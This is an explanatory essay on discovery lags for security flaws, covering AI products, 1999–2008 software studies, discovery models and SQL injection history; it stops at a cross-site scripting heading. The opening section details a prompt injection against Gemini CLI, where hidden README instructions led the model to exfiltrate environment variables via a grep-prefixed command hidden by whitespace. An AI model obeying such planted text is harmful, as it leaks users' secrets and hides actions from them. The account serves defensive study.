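# How long it takes to find the security flaws in newly deployed AI systems

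## What the delay is and which dates measure it

Software companies test their products before release but still miss security flaws, which users, researchers and attackers find later. The discovery lag is the time between a system's release and the discovery of a given flaw in it. It can last hours or more than a decade. The lag is more complicated for AI products such as chatbots and coding assistants, because part of their behaviour comes from a trained model and nobody wrote that part line by line.

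Google's Gemini CLI, for example, came out on 25 June 2025. It lets software developers use Google's Gemini model from a text terminal to explore and write code. Two days after the release, the security company Tracebit reported to Google that a malicious code project could make the program run an attacker's commands on the developer's computer. Tracebit hid instructions to the model in the project's README file, which introduces the project, inside a long standard software licence that an experienced engineer would recognise and skip. When the user asked about the project, the model read the whole file and followed the hidden instructions. It first requested permission to run grep, a harmless search command, which many users would approve for the rest of the session. Its next command also began with grep, but a second command on the same line sent the user's environment variables, where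 developers often keep passwords and access keys, to a remote server. Gemini CLI's permission check treated the whole line as a grep command and allowed it. A long run of blank characters kept the second command off the screen.

Google at first gave the report a low rating, raised it on 23 July, and released a corrected version two days after that.

### The parts of an AI product

Other parts of the system failed there as well as the model. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, describe most AI systems as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software, and note that attackers go for the weakest link, whichever layer it is in. The application code is the ordinary software around the model. It collects the user's input, passes it on, and decides what to do with the output. In Gemini CLI it included the permission check and the screen display.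 Another part is the tools and data the model can reach, such as files, web pages, a mailbox or, in this case, the command line of the user's machine. Many products also have safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they score as harmful.

A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can put something into it or get something out. An attack vector is one route through that surface. Gemini CLI's attack surface included every file of every code project that a user might open with it, and Tracebit's vector ran from a README file through the model to the command line. A company can therefore enlarge the attack surface by connecting the model to something new, without changing the model itself.

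Tracebit used a prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection was indirect because the model read the text in a file, though a web page or an email would also have worked. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or structuring requests that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the user is the victim. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a whole range of forbidden requests.

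### Flaws in code and flaws in behaviour

Gemini CLI's permission check had a flaw in its code. Engineers can trace such a flaw to specific lines and usually remove it with a small change. The model's tendency to follow instructions in a README file is a behavioural flaw, which appears with some probability and cannot be traced to specific lines of code.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this tendency is so hard to remove. A database can keep instructions apart from data, but a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single stream of text, and nothing in that process separates the developer's instructions from a stranger's document. Training and filters can make an injection less likely to work, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever rule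 it out. Google's fix to Gemini CLI is consistent with this. When Tracebit tried the same injection on the new version, the malicious command still appeared, but the user could now see it and had to approve the additional programs it called.

Some flaws also appear only occasionally, so finding them can take many attempts. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. A tester who makes 1,000 such requests has roughly a 10% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, while a million such requests from the public would produce about a hundred. Some of those users would not recognise the flaw, which makes it hard to say when anyone discovered it.

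AI companies make a similar distinction. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of their disclosure policies, quotes OpenAI's argument that model security issues do not fit well within reward programmes because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Sinha and colleagues note that ordinary computing also has long-lived flaws without a general fix, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. Engineers patch particular Spectre attacks where they can and add layers of protection around the rest, and Sinha and colleagues recommend much the same for AI.

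They also recommend distinguishing classes of flaw from instances. A class is a kind of weakness that recurs across products, such as prompt injection, and an instance is a single case in one product, such as the Gemini CLI attack. Each has its own discovery lag. Security researchers had been discussing prompt injection under that name since 2022, so Tracebit knew what to look for in June 2025, which makes the two-day lag less surprising.

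Individual flaws can be recorded in a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, where each entry is called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record. OpenAI publishes these records for its own products. A working group reporting to the CVE Board, which oversees the catalogue, has drafted guidance on when a flaw in an AI system should get a record. The group holds that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. That may be true, but the catalogue was also built for flaws in code. A jailbreak posted on social media may never get an entry, in which case there is no official date from which to measure the delay.

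### The dates in a flaw's life

Seven dates matter for the delay, and Gemini CLI has a public date for four of them.

| Date | What happens | Gemini CLI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The maker gives the product to its users | 25 June |
| First discovery | Someone, friendly or hostile, notices the flaw | Unknown, but no later than 27 June |
| Report | A finder tells the maker | 27 June |
| Fix | The maker releases a corrected version | 25 July |
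| Publication | The details become public | 28 July |
| Installation | Users put the corrected version on their machines | Differs from user to user |
| First attack | Someone uses the flaw to do harm | Tracebit mentions none |

The discovery lag was thus two days at most. Anyone who had only the publication date would have counted 33.

The dates do not always come in this order. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) found only a few constraints that always hold. A flaw must exist before the software's maker can discover it, and the maker discovers it no later than it is published or fixed. The first attack can come before or after the discovery, publication, or fix. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker knows of it or has a fix, but usage varies, which affects the counts. Bilge and Dumitras call an attack zero-day if it precedes public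 disclosure, while Google Threat Intelligence Group counts flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available.

Several practices aim to shift these dates in the defenders' favour. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its maker's consent to find its weaknesses, preferably before release. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix or a fixed period. That period is commonly 90 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's part in finding software flaws. Tracebit and Google took 31 days. A staged release gives a system to a few users first and widens access in steps, so that some flaws surface while few people are exposed to them.

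Users remain exposed to a flaw until its fix is installed. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) traced flaws in Maven, a large public collection of Java software packages, and found that a corrected release was ready at the time of public disclosure in about 82% of cases. In the others, the projects that depended on the faulty package waited weeks to months. Installation also takes time. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that in large organisations a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can change it for all users at once, but it cannot correct copies of a model that others have downloaded.

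Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or fix and its first use in an attack, and it is negative when attacks come first. The security firm Mandiant estimated the average, counted from the fix, at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and minus seven days for 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets the 2025 figure to mean that exploitation routinely begins before a patch is out. The figure covers only flaws that attackers used, and a minority used very early can make the average negative. Lbath and colleagues measured the typical time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws, and found that it did not shorten between 2022 and 2026.

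### Why most measured delays are upper bounds

Measuring the discovery lag requires the date a flaw was first discovered, which researchers can almost never observe. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected the public, machine-readable dates for 3,758 flaws with evidence of real attacks. They had a disclosure date for 98% of the flaws, a discovery date for 9.6%, and the date the flaw was reported to the maker for none. All but one of the discovery dates came from Red Hat, a distributor of other people's software, and recorded when Red Hat learned of the flaw, not when it was first discovered. More than half of the discovery dates fell after the flaw was already public.

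Researchers use the publication date instead of the discovery date. Lidestri and Rowe (2022), in *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, wanted to follow operating-system flaws from beginning to end but found no discovery date in any database they used, so they measured from the release of the earliest affected version to the flaw's appearance in the US National Vulnerability Database. Across 7,893 flaws, the median was 1,364 days (about three years and nine months). Only about 36% of the fixes came out after publication, so in most cases the maker already knew about the flaw by then.

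Attackers who find a flaw have good reason to keep it secret, which widens the gap. Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had appeared before the flaw they exploited became public. They found 18 such flaws, which had been under attack for an average of 312 days, and in one case for 30 months, before they became public. For 11 of the 18, nobody had previously known about the early attacks. Other people may not find the same flaw soon, either. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that someone else finds only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, and at that rate more than half would still be secret after ten years. In Gemini CLI, by contrast, several people independently found at least the faulty permission check within a month. Easy flaws in a new and prominent product are probably rediscovered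 far more often than the ones that governments and criminals keep secret.

For any single flaw, the time from release to publication is an upper bound on the true discovery lag. An average over many flaws is not, because a study can include only published flaws, and those still hidden may have the longest lags. The date of first attack has a similar weakness. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) warn in *Think Fast* that first attacks often go undisclosed and that some probably happen unseen before the recorded one. Labelling errors can distort the results even more. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one of their feeds had logged the publication of attack code as an attack. After they corrected this, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

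With AI products, the starting date can be uncertain too. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which has several model families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most forms for reporting AI flaws ask only for the model's name. If a report names only "Claude", it is unclear which release to measure the delay from, and a staged release adds several more possible starting dates.

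Older research on ordinary software often avoids part of this problem by measuring only the time to the first flaw. The honeymoon period is the time from a program's release to its first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability. In mass-market programs, it has often been longer than the time between the first vulnerability and the second.

The reasons for the delay's length are less clear than its definition. A common view is that flaws surface gradually, as people become familiar with a system and learn how to misuse it. The delay may also depend on scale of use, since rare failures take many attempts to find and a popular product gets those attempts sooner. Or it may depend mostly on search effort, meaning how many capable people are trying to break the product and what they stand to gain. If new connections to other systems are the main cause, new flaws would instead appear in an old,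 well-studied model when someone links it to a mailbox or a command line. The Gemini CLI case doesn't show which explanation is right, because the product was new, prominent and connected to a command line, and the finders already knew the class of attack. A comparison needs cases that differ more from one another, and ordinary software is the place to start because it has the longest records.

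## Mass-market software, 1999 to 2008

Users find ordinary bugs fastest just after a release, because they run into the obvious ones early and, once the maker fixes those, the rest are harder to trigger. Software companies use mathematical models of this pattern to decide when a product is ready to ship. If security flaws followed the same pattern, a new program would be most vulnerable in its first weeks, and code that had been in use for years would be safe to reuse in the next product.

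In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues tested this expectation on 38 of the most popular software products of the time, including Windows, Mac OS X, Linux and other operating systems, the main web browsers, and widely used server and desktop programs. They found release dates for 700 versions and collected more than 30,000 flaws published between January 1999 and January 2008, counting only those for which someone had demonstrated a practical exploit. They dated each flaw by the day a recognised source first made it public. They also checked and corrected more than 3,000 entries by hand because the public records were inconsistent about which versions a flaw affected.

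### The honeymoon effect

The honeymoon period, from release to first published flaw, ranged from one day to over three years. To compare such different products, Clark and colleagues divided this period by the time between the first and second published flaws in the same release. They called the result the honeymoon ratio. A program whose first flaw appears after 90 days and whose second follows 60 days later has a ratio of 1.5. If flaws were discovered fastest just after release, most ratios would be below 1.

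Of the 700 releases, 431 (62%) had a ratio above 1. The median was 1.54, and excluding minor updates raised it to 1.8.

| Clark and colleagues' results | All releases | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median honeymoon, in days | 110 | 115 | 98 |
| Median honeymoon ratio | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| First flaws also present in earlier versions | 77% | 83% | 59% |
| First flaws with a known exploit at release | 21% | 18% | 34% |
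| Median honeymoon after allowing for those, in days | 83 | 89 | 60 |

If people found flaws at random and at a steady pace, either interval would be equally likely to be the longer one, so about half the releases would have a ratio above 1 and the median ratio would be 1. The real figures are higher, but not by much. The share of releases with a honeymoon was 71% for 2002, but 50% for 2001 and 49% for 2004. The 700 releases are also not independent tests, because versions of a product share code, and one published flaw can be the first for several of them.

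About 21% of first flaws did not have to be discovered, because an exploit for them was already circulating when the software was released. On the day Microsoft officially released Windows 7, testers found that several viruses written for Windows XP also worked on it. When Clark and colleagues allowed for such cases, the median ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.0, so the typical release no longer had a honeymoon in their sense. It is unclear why their open-source and closed-source releases add up to 679, not 700, and why both groups have a median ratio below the overall one. The direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its exact size.

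### Why familiarity might matter more than quality

Clark and colleagues concluded that, early in a release's life, attackers' familiarity with the software matters more than the quality of its code. Their main evidence is that 77% of the first flaws found in new versions were also present in at least one earlier version. Most of those had gone unnoticed there, sometimes for years, so they were presumably not easy to find. If easy flaws were found first, the first one found in a new version should often be a simple mistake in new code.

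This argument needs a correction for the amount of old code in a new version. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. They found that at least 61% of its code had not changed in seven and a half years, and that 62% of the flaws reported in that time were already there at the start. Even random searching would therefore turn up mostly old flaws. The 77% is still evidence against the idea that years of use rid code of flaws, because if they did, old code would account for a smaller share of the flaws found than of the program.

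The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to the release as when it was inherited from an earlier version. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the time attackers need to learn a program. Someone who has studied version 4 already understands the parts reused in version 5, but still has to study the new code. Reused code therefore shortens the honeymoon, contrary to the usual advice that it is safer because it has been in use longer.

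Familiarity with the code cannot be the only factor, though, since 62% of the releases whose first flaw was an old one still had a honeymoon. Access to the source code did not shorten the wait either. The median was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 for closed-source ones.

Clark and colleagues also point to Windows Vista, which Microsoft built with new secure development practices. As evidence that they worked, Microsoft cited 66 flaws in Vista's first year against 119 in the older Windows XP. But XP had been on sale for six years by then, and had only 28 flaws in its own first year. Vista's higher first-year count fits the view that attackers had accumulated knowledge of Windows. It would also fit an increase in the number of people searching for flaws, which the study did not measure.

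They suggest three possible reasons why a second flaw tends to follow the first more quickly:

- The second flaw may be of a similar type, so that knowledge of the first leads to it.
- The tools and methods that someone developed to find the first flaw may make others cheaper to find.
- News of the first flaw may attract other attackers, who see it as a sign of weakness.

The explanations based on similar types of flaw and reusable tools both depend on what searchers have learned about the program. Attackers who respond to the news add search effort even if they know nothing special about the program. Clark and colleagues left testing these explanations to later work.

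### Publication dates in place of discovery dates

All of these intervals are measured to or from publication dates, which are usually used when discovery dates weren't recorded. This can make a honeymoon appear where none exists, because the time from release to first publication includes the whole delay between discovering a flaw and announcing it, while the time between two publications includes only the difference between two such delays.

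If researchers find one flaw 100 days after a release and a second 100 days later, and each becomes public 54 days after it is found, the public record shows a honeymoon of 154 days before the first flaw and a gap of 100 days between the two. The ratio is 1.54, the same as the median that Clark and colleagues found, even though the pace of discovery never changed.

Delays of this length did occur. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) identified 14 flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 that two or more people had reported independently. The time from first report to publication ranged from 43 to 758 days, with a median of about 110, coincidentally the same as the median honeymoon. Flaws with slow fixes are probably over-represented among the 14, because a long wait leaves more time for a second report.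 Ozment had the impression that Microsoft usually needed less than three months.

A shorter delay would be enough, however. A honeymoon of 110 days and a ratio of 1.54 imply, very roughly, a gap of 70 days between the first flaw and the second. If software makers typically knew about a flaw for 40 days before it was published, the first discovery would also have taken about 70 days.

Two other results suggest that the delay does not fully explain the honeymoon effect. Clark and colleagues found that the time from the first flaw to the second also tended to be longer than the time from the second to the third, although this effect was weaker and varied by product. A constant delay cannot lengthen the time between the first two flaws. Open-source projects also had long honeymoons, and some fixed flaws very quickly; OpenBSD's developers said that writing and releasing a proper fix typically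 took them about an hour. However, open-source releases had the lower honeymoon ratio, as one would expect if slow publication by commercial makers inflated the closed-source figure. The honeymoon effect is probably real, but smaller than the published ratio implies.

Publication dates are an even worse guide to what attackers know. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the American research institute RAND analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. They estimated that an average of 6.9 years passes between a zero-day's first private discovery and its public disclosure. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed private for more than nine and a half years. A program can therefore be in its honeymoon as far as the public knows while a few people can already break into it.

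### The logistic model of discovery

Clark and colleagues looked only at the first few flaws in each release. A related line of research tries to describe the whole sequence with one equation. Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2005), reasoned that few people examine a new operating system, that attention grows as more people install it, and that it fades when a newer system arrives. Meanwhile the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks. Their model is

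dy/dt = A·y·(B − y)

where t is the time since release, y is the number of flaws found so far, and dy/dt is the rate at which people find more. B is the total number that anyone will ever find, and A is a constant that sets the speed. Researchers estimate A and B by fitting the curve to the recorded flaws. The factor y grows with time and stands for rising attention, while the factor (B − y) shrinks as the supply runs down. Solving the equation gives an S-shaped curve:

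y(t) = B / (1 + B·C·e^(−A·B·t))

C is a constant that depends on the starting value of y, which must be above zero because the equation gives no growth when y is zero.

For example, a product with B = 100 flaws, A = 0.002 per month, and two known flaws at the start has C = 0.49. At first people find 0.002 × 2 × 98, or about 0.4 flaws a month. The rate peaks at A·B²/4, or 5 a month, after about 19 months, when they have found half the flaws.

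| Months since release | Flaws found so far | Found in the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 12 | 18 | 12 |
| 18 | 43 | 25 |
| 24 | 71 | 28 |
| 30 | 89 | 18 |
| 36 | 96 | 7 |

Alhazmi and Malaiya call the three phases of the curve learning, linear and saturation. The linear phase lasts 2.63/(A·B), or about 13 months here, and 58 of the 100 flaws are found in it. Someone who checked the product after six months and found only six flaws might think it unusually secure, even though 94 remained undiscovered.

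The curve fitted the records for Windows 95 well, because that system was near the end of its life by 2005. Windows XP was still near the peak of its popularity, and its known flaws had accumulated at an almost constant rate, which several other models fitted as well. Alhazmi and Malaiya expected the rate for XP to drop eventually, and it did. *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software* (Singh, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 flaws for XP in 2002, a peak of 115 in 2007, and 2 in 2017.

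Predicting the total while a product is still in use is much harder. Singh and colleagues, using a close relative of the logistic model, estimated that XP had 456 flaws in total when they modelled it alone and 5,022 when they modelled it together with Vista. The database had recorded 834. They interpret the higher estimate as a sign that many flaws in XP remain undiscovered, but an estimate that changes elevenfold with the form of the model is weak evidence for that.

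In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2007), Ozment argued that most of this research was theoretically unsound. One of his objections was that the models use calendar time, which treats a week in which fifty experts examine a program the same as a week in which nobody does. Alhazmi and Malaiya had proposed using the number of installations to measure effort, but Ozment saw no evidence that the number of people looking for flaws follows the number of users. People may instead choose a program because it is in the news.

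He also objected to the assumption that each discovery is independent of the others. Researchers at Purdue University had found that about a third of the time, two successive flaws in a product were of the same type, which suggests that people who find one flaw look for similar ones. This resembles one of the causes that Clark and colleagues later proposed for the honeymoon effect. The models also treat software as fixed, although makers add features, and with them new flaws, while researchers are counting.

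According to Ozment's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (2007), people who report a flaw often test only the current version of a program. The database may then omit older versions that have the same flaw. In the tail of the curve, those versions appear to run out of flaws when people have only stopped checking them.

Ozment also compared published predictions of the final number of flaws in seven products. The plain logistic model had a larger average error than a straight line on five of the seven. For Windows 2000, the logistic model's error was 29% and the straight line's was 5%. A version of the logistic model that also used data from earlier releases had the lowest error on five products, though never below 15%.

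Clark and colleagues found that their data supported the S-shaped curve in Alhazmi and Malaiya's model, but that the model's three phases did not describe those data accurately. Joh (2017), in *Extended linear vulnerability discovery process*, found that a straight line fits the flaws in all Windows versions combined better than those in each version alone. That would make sense if each new version brought new flaws and new attention before the flaws in the previous one ran out.

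### Whether finding flaws uses them up

If a product has a limited stock of flaws, each one its maker fixes leaves fewer for attackers. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, presented in 2004 and revised in 2005, Rescorla asked whether the records show any such depletion. The question matters because attackers learn of a published flaw at once, while many users are slow to install the fix. An unpublished flaw does no harm unless someone hostile also discovers it.

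Rescorla put this as an inequality. Let p be the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, C_priv the cost of attacks while only a few people know of it, and C_pub the cost of attacks after it becomes public. Publishing reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, p has to exceed 80%. That is plausible only when the stock of flaws is small enough for different searchers to keep finding the same ones, in which case the rate of discovery should fall as the stock shrinks.

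Rescorla tested this on 1,391 flaws from a US government index, using the earliest affected version to estimate when each had entered the software. For four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) he found no reliable downward trend. When he grouped the flaws by year of introduction, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He then pooled all the data, which he knew would exaggerate the decline, and estimated that half of the flaws would be found in about 2.5 years. The data were also consistent with no depletion, and he could not show that finding and publishing flaws was worth the effort.

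The records also contained evidence that p was not negligible. Ozment found that 14 of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, or 7.7%, had been independently rediscovered. That is far below 80%, but it covers only the period when Microsoft was working on a fix, and he thought it was an undercount.

Ozment and Schechter answered the question about depletion with better data than Rescorla's, which often had the wrong introduction dates. They took every flaw reported in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005 and traced it by hand through the project's complete record of code changes to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already present in version 2.3, the starting point of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 55 in the first seven six-month periods to 29 in the last seven, and they found strong statistical evidence for the trend. The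 decline was slow, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

This is very close to Rescorla's best-case estimate of 2.5 years. Both sides agreed that any depletion is slow, but disagreed about whether the evidence showed it at all. Ozment and Schechter had chosen OpenBSD because its developers worked unusually hard to find and remove flaws, which made a decline more likely there than in other systems. The decline they found therefore does not show that Windows was improving at the same rate.

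They also could not rule out that people had lost interest in the old code, since flaw reports do not include how many people searched or for how long. The amount of effort does vary. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012, *Software Security Economics*) found that the number of people fixing flaws in Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

Longer records support the idea that the supply of flaws runs down in at least some products. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (2022), Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws for its size as OpenBSD.

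Ablon and Bogart's RAND study estimated that 5.7% of privately held zero-days are rediscovered each year. Ozment's 7.7% rediscovery rate accumulated over a few months, which implies a much faster pace. The samples probably explain the difference, since easy flaws drop out of a secret stockpile early but can still appear in Microsoft's bulletins. On the RAND figure, fixing a randomly chosen flaw would seldom eliminate one that an attacker holds in secret.

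How many flaws searchers can find also depends on their methods. Ozment noted that a new technique can cause a burst of discoveries in unchanged software, and AI tools have recently had a similar effect, with a surge in vulnerability records in 2026. Rescorla limited his argument to new instances of known classes of flaw, and allowed that research into new classes might well be worthwhile. When researchers first describe a class, they can find examples of it in programs that people have used safely for years.

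## SQL injection and cross-site scripting on the web

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases, and an attacker who uses SQL injection gets text typed into a website to run as part of such a command. The first widely read description was *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, which Jeff Forristal published as rain.forest.puppy (1998) in the online hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998. It covered SQL injection as one of about a dozen weaknesses in web server software. Criminals started to use SQL injection on a large scale more than nine years later.

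### How a visitor's text becomes a command

Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. A visitor types Austen, and the program behind the page pastes the name into a command:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. Now suppose another visitor types `nobody' OR 'a' = 'a` into the same box. The program pastes that in as well, and the database receives

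`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'nobody' OR 'a' = 'a'`

The quotation mark after "nobody" ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every book, and the site lists the whole catalogue. That does no harm in a library, but on a table of customers it would list every customer. Forristal showed that on Microsoft SQL Server 6.5 an attacker could also add a second command after the first. The added command runs with the website's rights, so the attacker doesn't need a database password.

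One defence is to filter what visitors type. In SQL, two quotation marks in a row inside text stand for one ordinary mark, so a program can double every mark it receives. The visitor's text above then becomes an odd name that matches no author. One type of Microsoft web page did this automatically in 1998, but Forristal pointed out that SQL puts no quotation marks around numbers. If the library's site looks up a book by its number, a visitor can change `7` to `7 OR 1 = 1`, which contains no quotation marks for the filter to double.

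A parameterised query avoids the problem. The program sends the command with a placeholder in it, and sends the visitor's text separately:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command without the visitor's text. It then compares that text with the authors' names, whatever characters the text contains. Microsoft's *SQL Injection Attack* (2008) describes the advantage as separating executable code from data. Language models lack this separation. But a placeholder can stand only for a value, so if visitors can choose which table to search, the program still has to check their choice against a list of allowed tables.

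Forristal recommended much the same fix in 1998, on the day the flaw became public. He listed doubling the quotation marks and checking that numbers were numbers, but thought it best to store the commands in the database and pass the visitor's text to them as parameters.

### From the first article to mass attacks

According to Forristal, a colleague had told Microsoft about the problem, and Microsoft had replied that it was not a problem. Allaire, which made the web development tool ColdFusion, responded publicly within six weeks. In *Multiple SQL Statements in Dynamic Queries* (1999), it told customers that this was "not a security issue with ColdFusion itself" and that developers and database administrators were responsible for guarding against it. ColdFusion already handled quotation marks in most cases, so the main risk was again in numeric values, and Allaire explained how to check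 them.

Both companies had a point, because the flaw was in code that their customers had written, and no single patch could fix it for everyone. But the companies influenced how easy the safe method was to use. A columnist for eWeek recalled in 2008 that he had built websites in 1998 and 1999 "the obvious way", by pasting visitors' input into commands, because the old Microsoft tools made that easy. ColdFusion later gained a tag that sends a visitor's input as a parameter, and its manual covers the tag under the heading *Enhancing security with cfqueryparam*.

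Developers who knew about the flaw did not always remove it. *How I hacked PacketStorm*, which Forristal published in February 2000 under the name rain forest puppy (2000), described how he broke into the discussion forum of a well-known security website. He had changed a word in the forum's web address out of curiosity, and the error message showed him part of the database command. The forum's programmers had protected almost every field by doubling the quotation marks, but in a trial version of the software he found four numeric fields with no check at all. He used the one that set the order of messages to make himself an administrator, and gained access to about 800 users' scrambled passwords. He wrote that most applications did not check their numeric fields either.

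The amount of existing code was another obstacle. In August 2000, a ColdFusion developer asked a PostgreSQL mailing list how to stop the database from accepting several commands at once. The developer understood the attack and knew how to check the input, but had almost 2,000 queries to go through. Disabling multiple commands would have blocked an added second command, but not input such as `7 OR 1 = 1`.

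Researchers were finding the flaw in large numbers by the middle of the decade. For years, MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the CVE catalogue, had recorded more buffer overflows than any other type of flaw. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a piece of memory than fits there. MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* reports that web flaws overtook buffer overflows in 2005. In MITRE's samples of the catalogue for 2006, 21.5% of records were for cross-site scripting, 14% for SQL injection and 7.9% for buffer overflows, according to Dark Reading's *Cross-Site Scripting* (2006).

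The first very large attacks came in 2008. On 24 April, Patrik (2008), in *Mass SQL Injection*, a post on the blog of the security company F-Secure, reported that a Google search found more than 510,000 web pages that attackers had altered. Sites belonging to the United Nations and the British government were among the victims, according to Virus Bulletin's *Mass attack infects over half a million web pages* (2008). The attack worked in four steps:

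1. The attackers looked for pages whose address contained a value, such as an article number, and added their own command to it.
2. The command made the database list all of its own text fields.
3. It then added a link to a malicious script to each of those fields.
4. When people visited the site, the script tried to install a program on their computers that targeted online games.

The command got the field names from each site's database, so it worked on all the sites without the attackers having to study each one. They had also written most of the command as one long hexadecimal number. The part that Patrik published contains no quotation marks, so a filter that only doubled quotation marks would not have changed it.

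Tom Cross, who managed security research at IBM, said in eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) that SQL injection had been known for 11 years, but that criminals had learned to use it broadly only in the previous year or year and a half. eWeek's *SQL Attacks* (2009) cites a count of more than half a million affected sites in 2008. This is a much larger claim than half a million affected pages, since one site can have thousands of pages.

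Ignorance among attackers cannot explain the nine-year delay, because the method was public. A likely reason is that there were few targets at first. In eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered?*, Forristal recalled that few websites used full SQL Server databases in 1998, and that many used the simpler Microsoft Access. Profit probably mattered too. According to ITPro's *Timeline* (2008), the attackers who used SQL injection on the UN's website in August 2007 wanted to deface it in protest, whereas those of 2008 wanted to infect its visitors. Automation then made it worthwhile to attack sites that were too small to target individually. It is unclear from accounts of the time which of these reasons mattered most.

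Microsoft had no patch. Sisk (2008), in *Questions about Web Server Attacks*, wrote on the company's behalf that the attackers were not using any new vulnerability and that web developers had to follow good practice. In June, Microsoft (2008) published an advisory with three tools. A scanner from Hewlett-Packard looked for vulnerable pages. A second tool searched source code for the flaw, but only in the older of Microsoft's two web programming systems. The third tool filtered out suspicious requests, and Microsoft called it a stopgap while developers repaired their applications.

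### The OWASP Top 10

Since 2003, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) has published a list of the ten most serious security risks for web applications. The list's injection category includes SQL injection and similar attacks on other systems, such as the operating system's command line.

| Edition | Rank of injection | Rank of cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 6 | 4 |
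| 2004 | 6 | 4 |
| 2007 | 2 | 1 |
| 2010 | 1 | 2 |
| 2013 | 1 | 3 |
| 2017 | 1 | 7 |
| 2021 | 3 | Merged into injection |
| 2025 | 5 | Merged into injection |

The 2003 ranks come from SecurityWeek. Injection first reached the top of OWASP's list in 2010 (*Top 10 2010-A1-Injection*), more than eleven years after Forristal's article, and it was still first in 2013 (*Top 10 2013-Top 10*) and 2017 (*Top 10 2017 Release Notes*).

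The ranks are a rough guide, because OWASP has changed its method several times. *Top 10 2007-Methodology* (2007) explains that the 2007 edition was based on MITRE's data for 2006, which favoured the kinds of flaw that researchers like to look for. The jump from sixth place to second may therefore reflect more searching as well as more danger. The latest edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), used data that organisations contributed on more than 2.8 million applications, and measured the share with at least one flaw of each type. OWASP also reserved two of the ten places for risks chosen in a survey of practitioners, because a new type of flaw can take years to become testable at scale, so test results lag behind what experts already know.

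*A03:2021* (2021) shows that injection has fallen in OWASP's ranking since 2017, even though OWASP widened the category in 2021 to include cross-site scripting. That suggests a real decline relative to other risks. OWASP now describes SQL injection as infrequent but high in impact, and cross-site scripting as frequent but lower in impact. In 2017, a security vendor quoted in INCIBE's *OWASP publishes the Top 10* found that 27.6% of the applications it analysed were vulnerable to SQL injection. The vendor's sample is not representative of the whole web, but the figure shows that the flaw was still common 19 years after it became public.

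### Cross-site scripting

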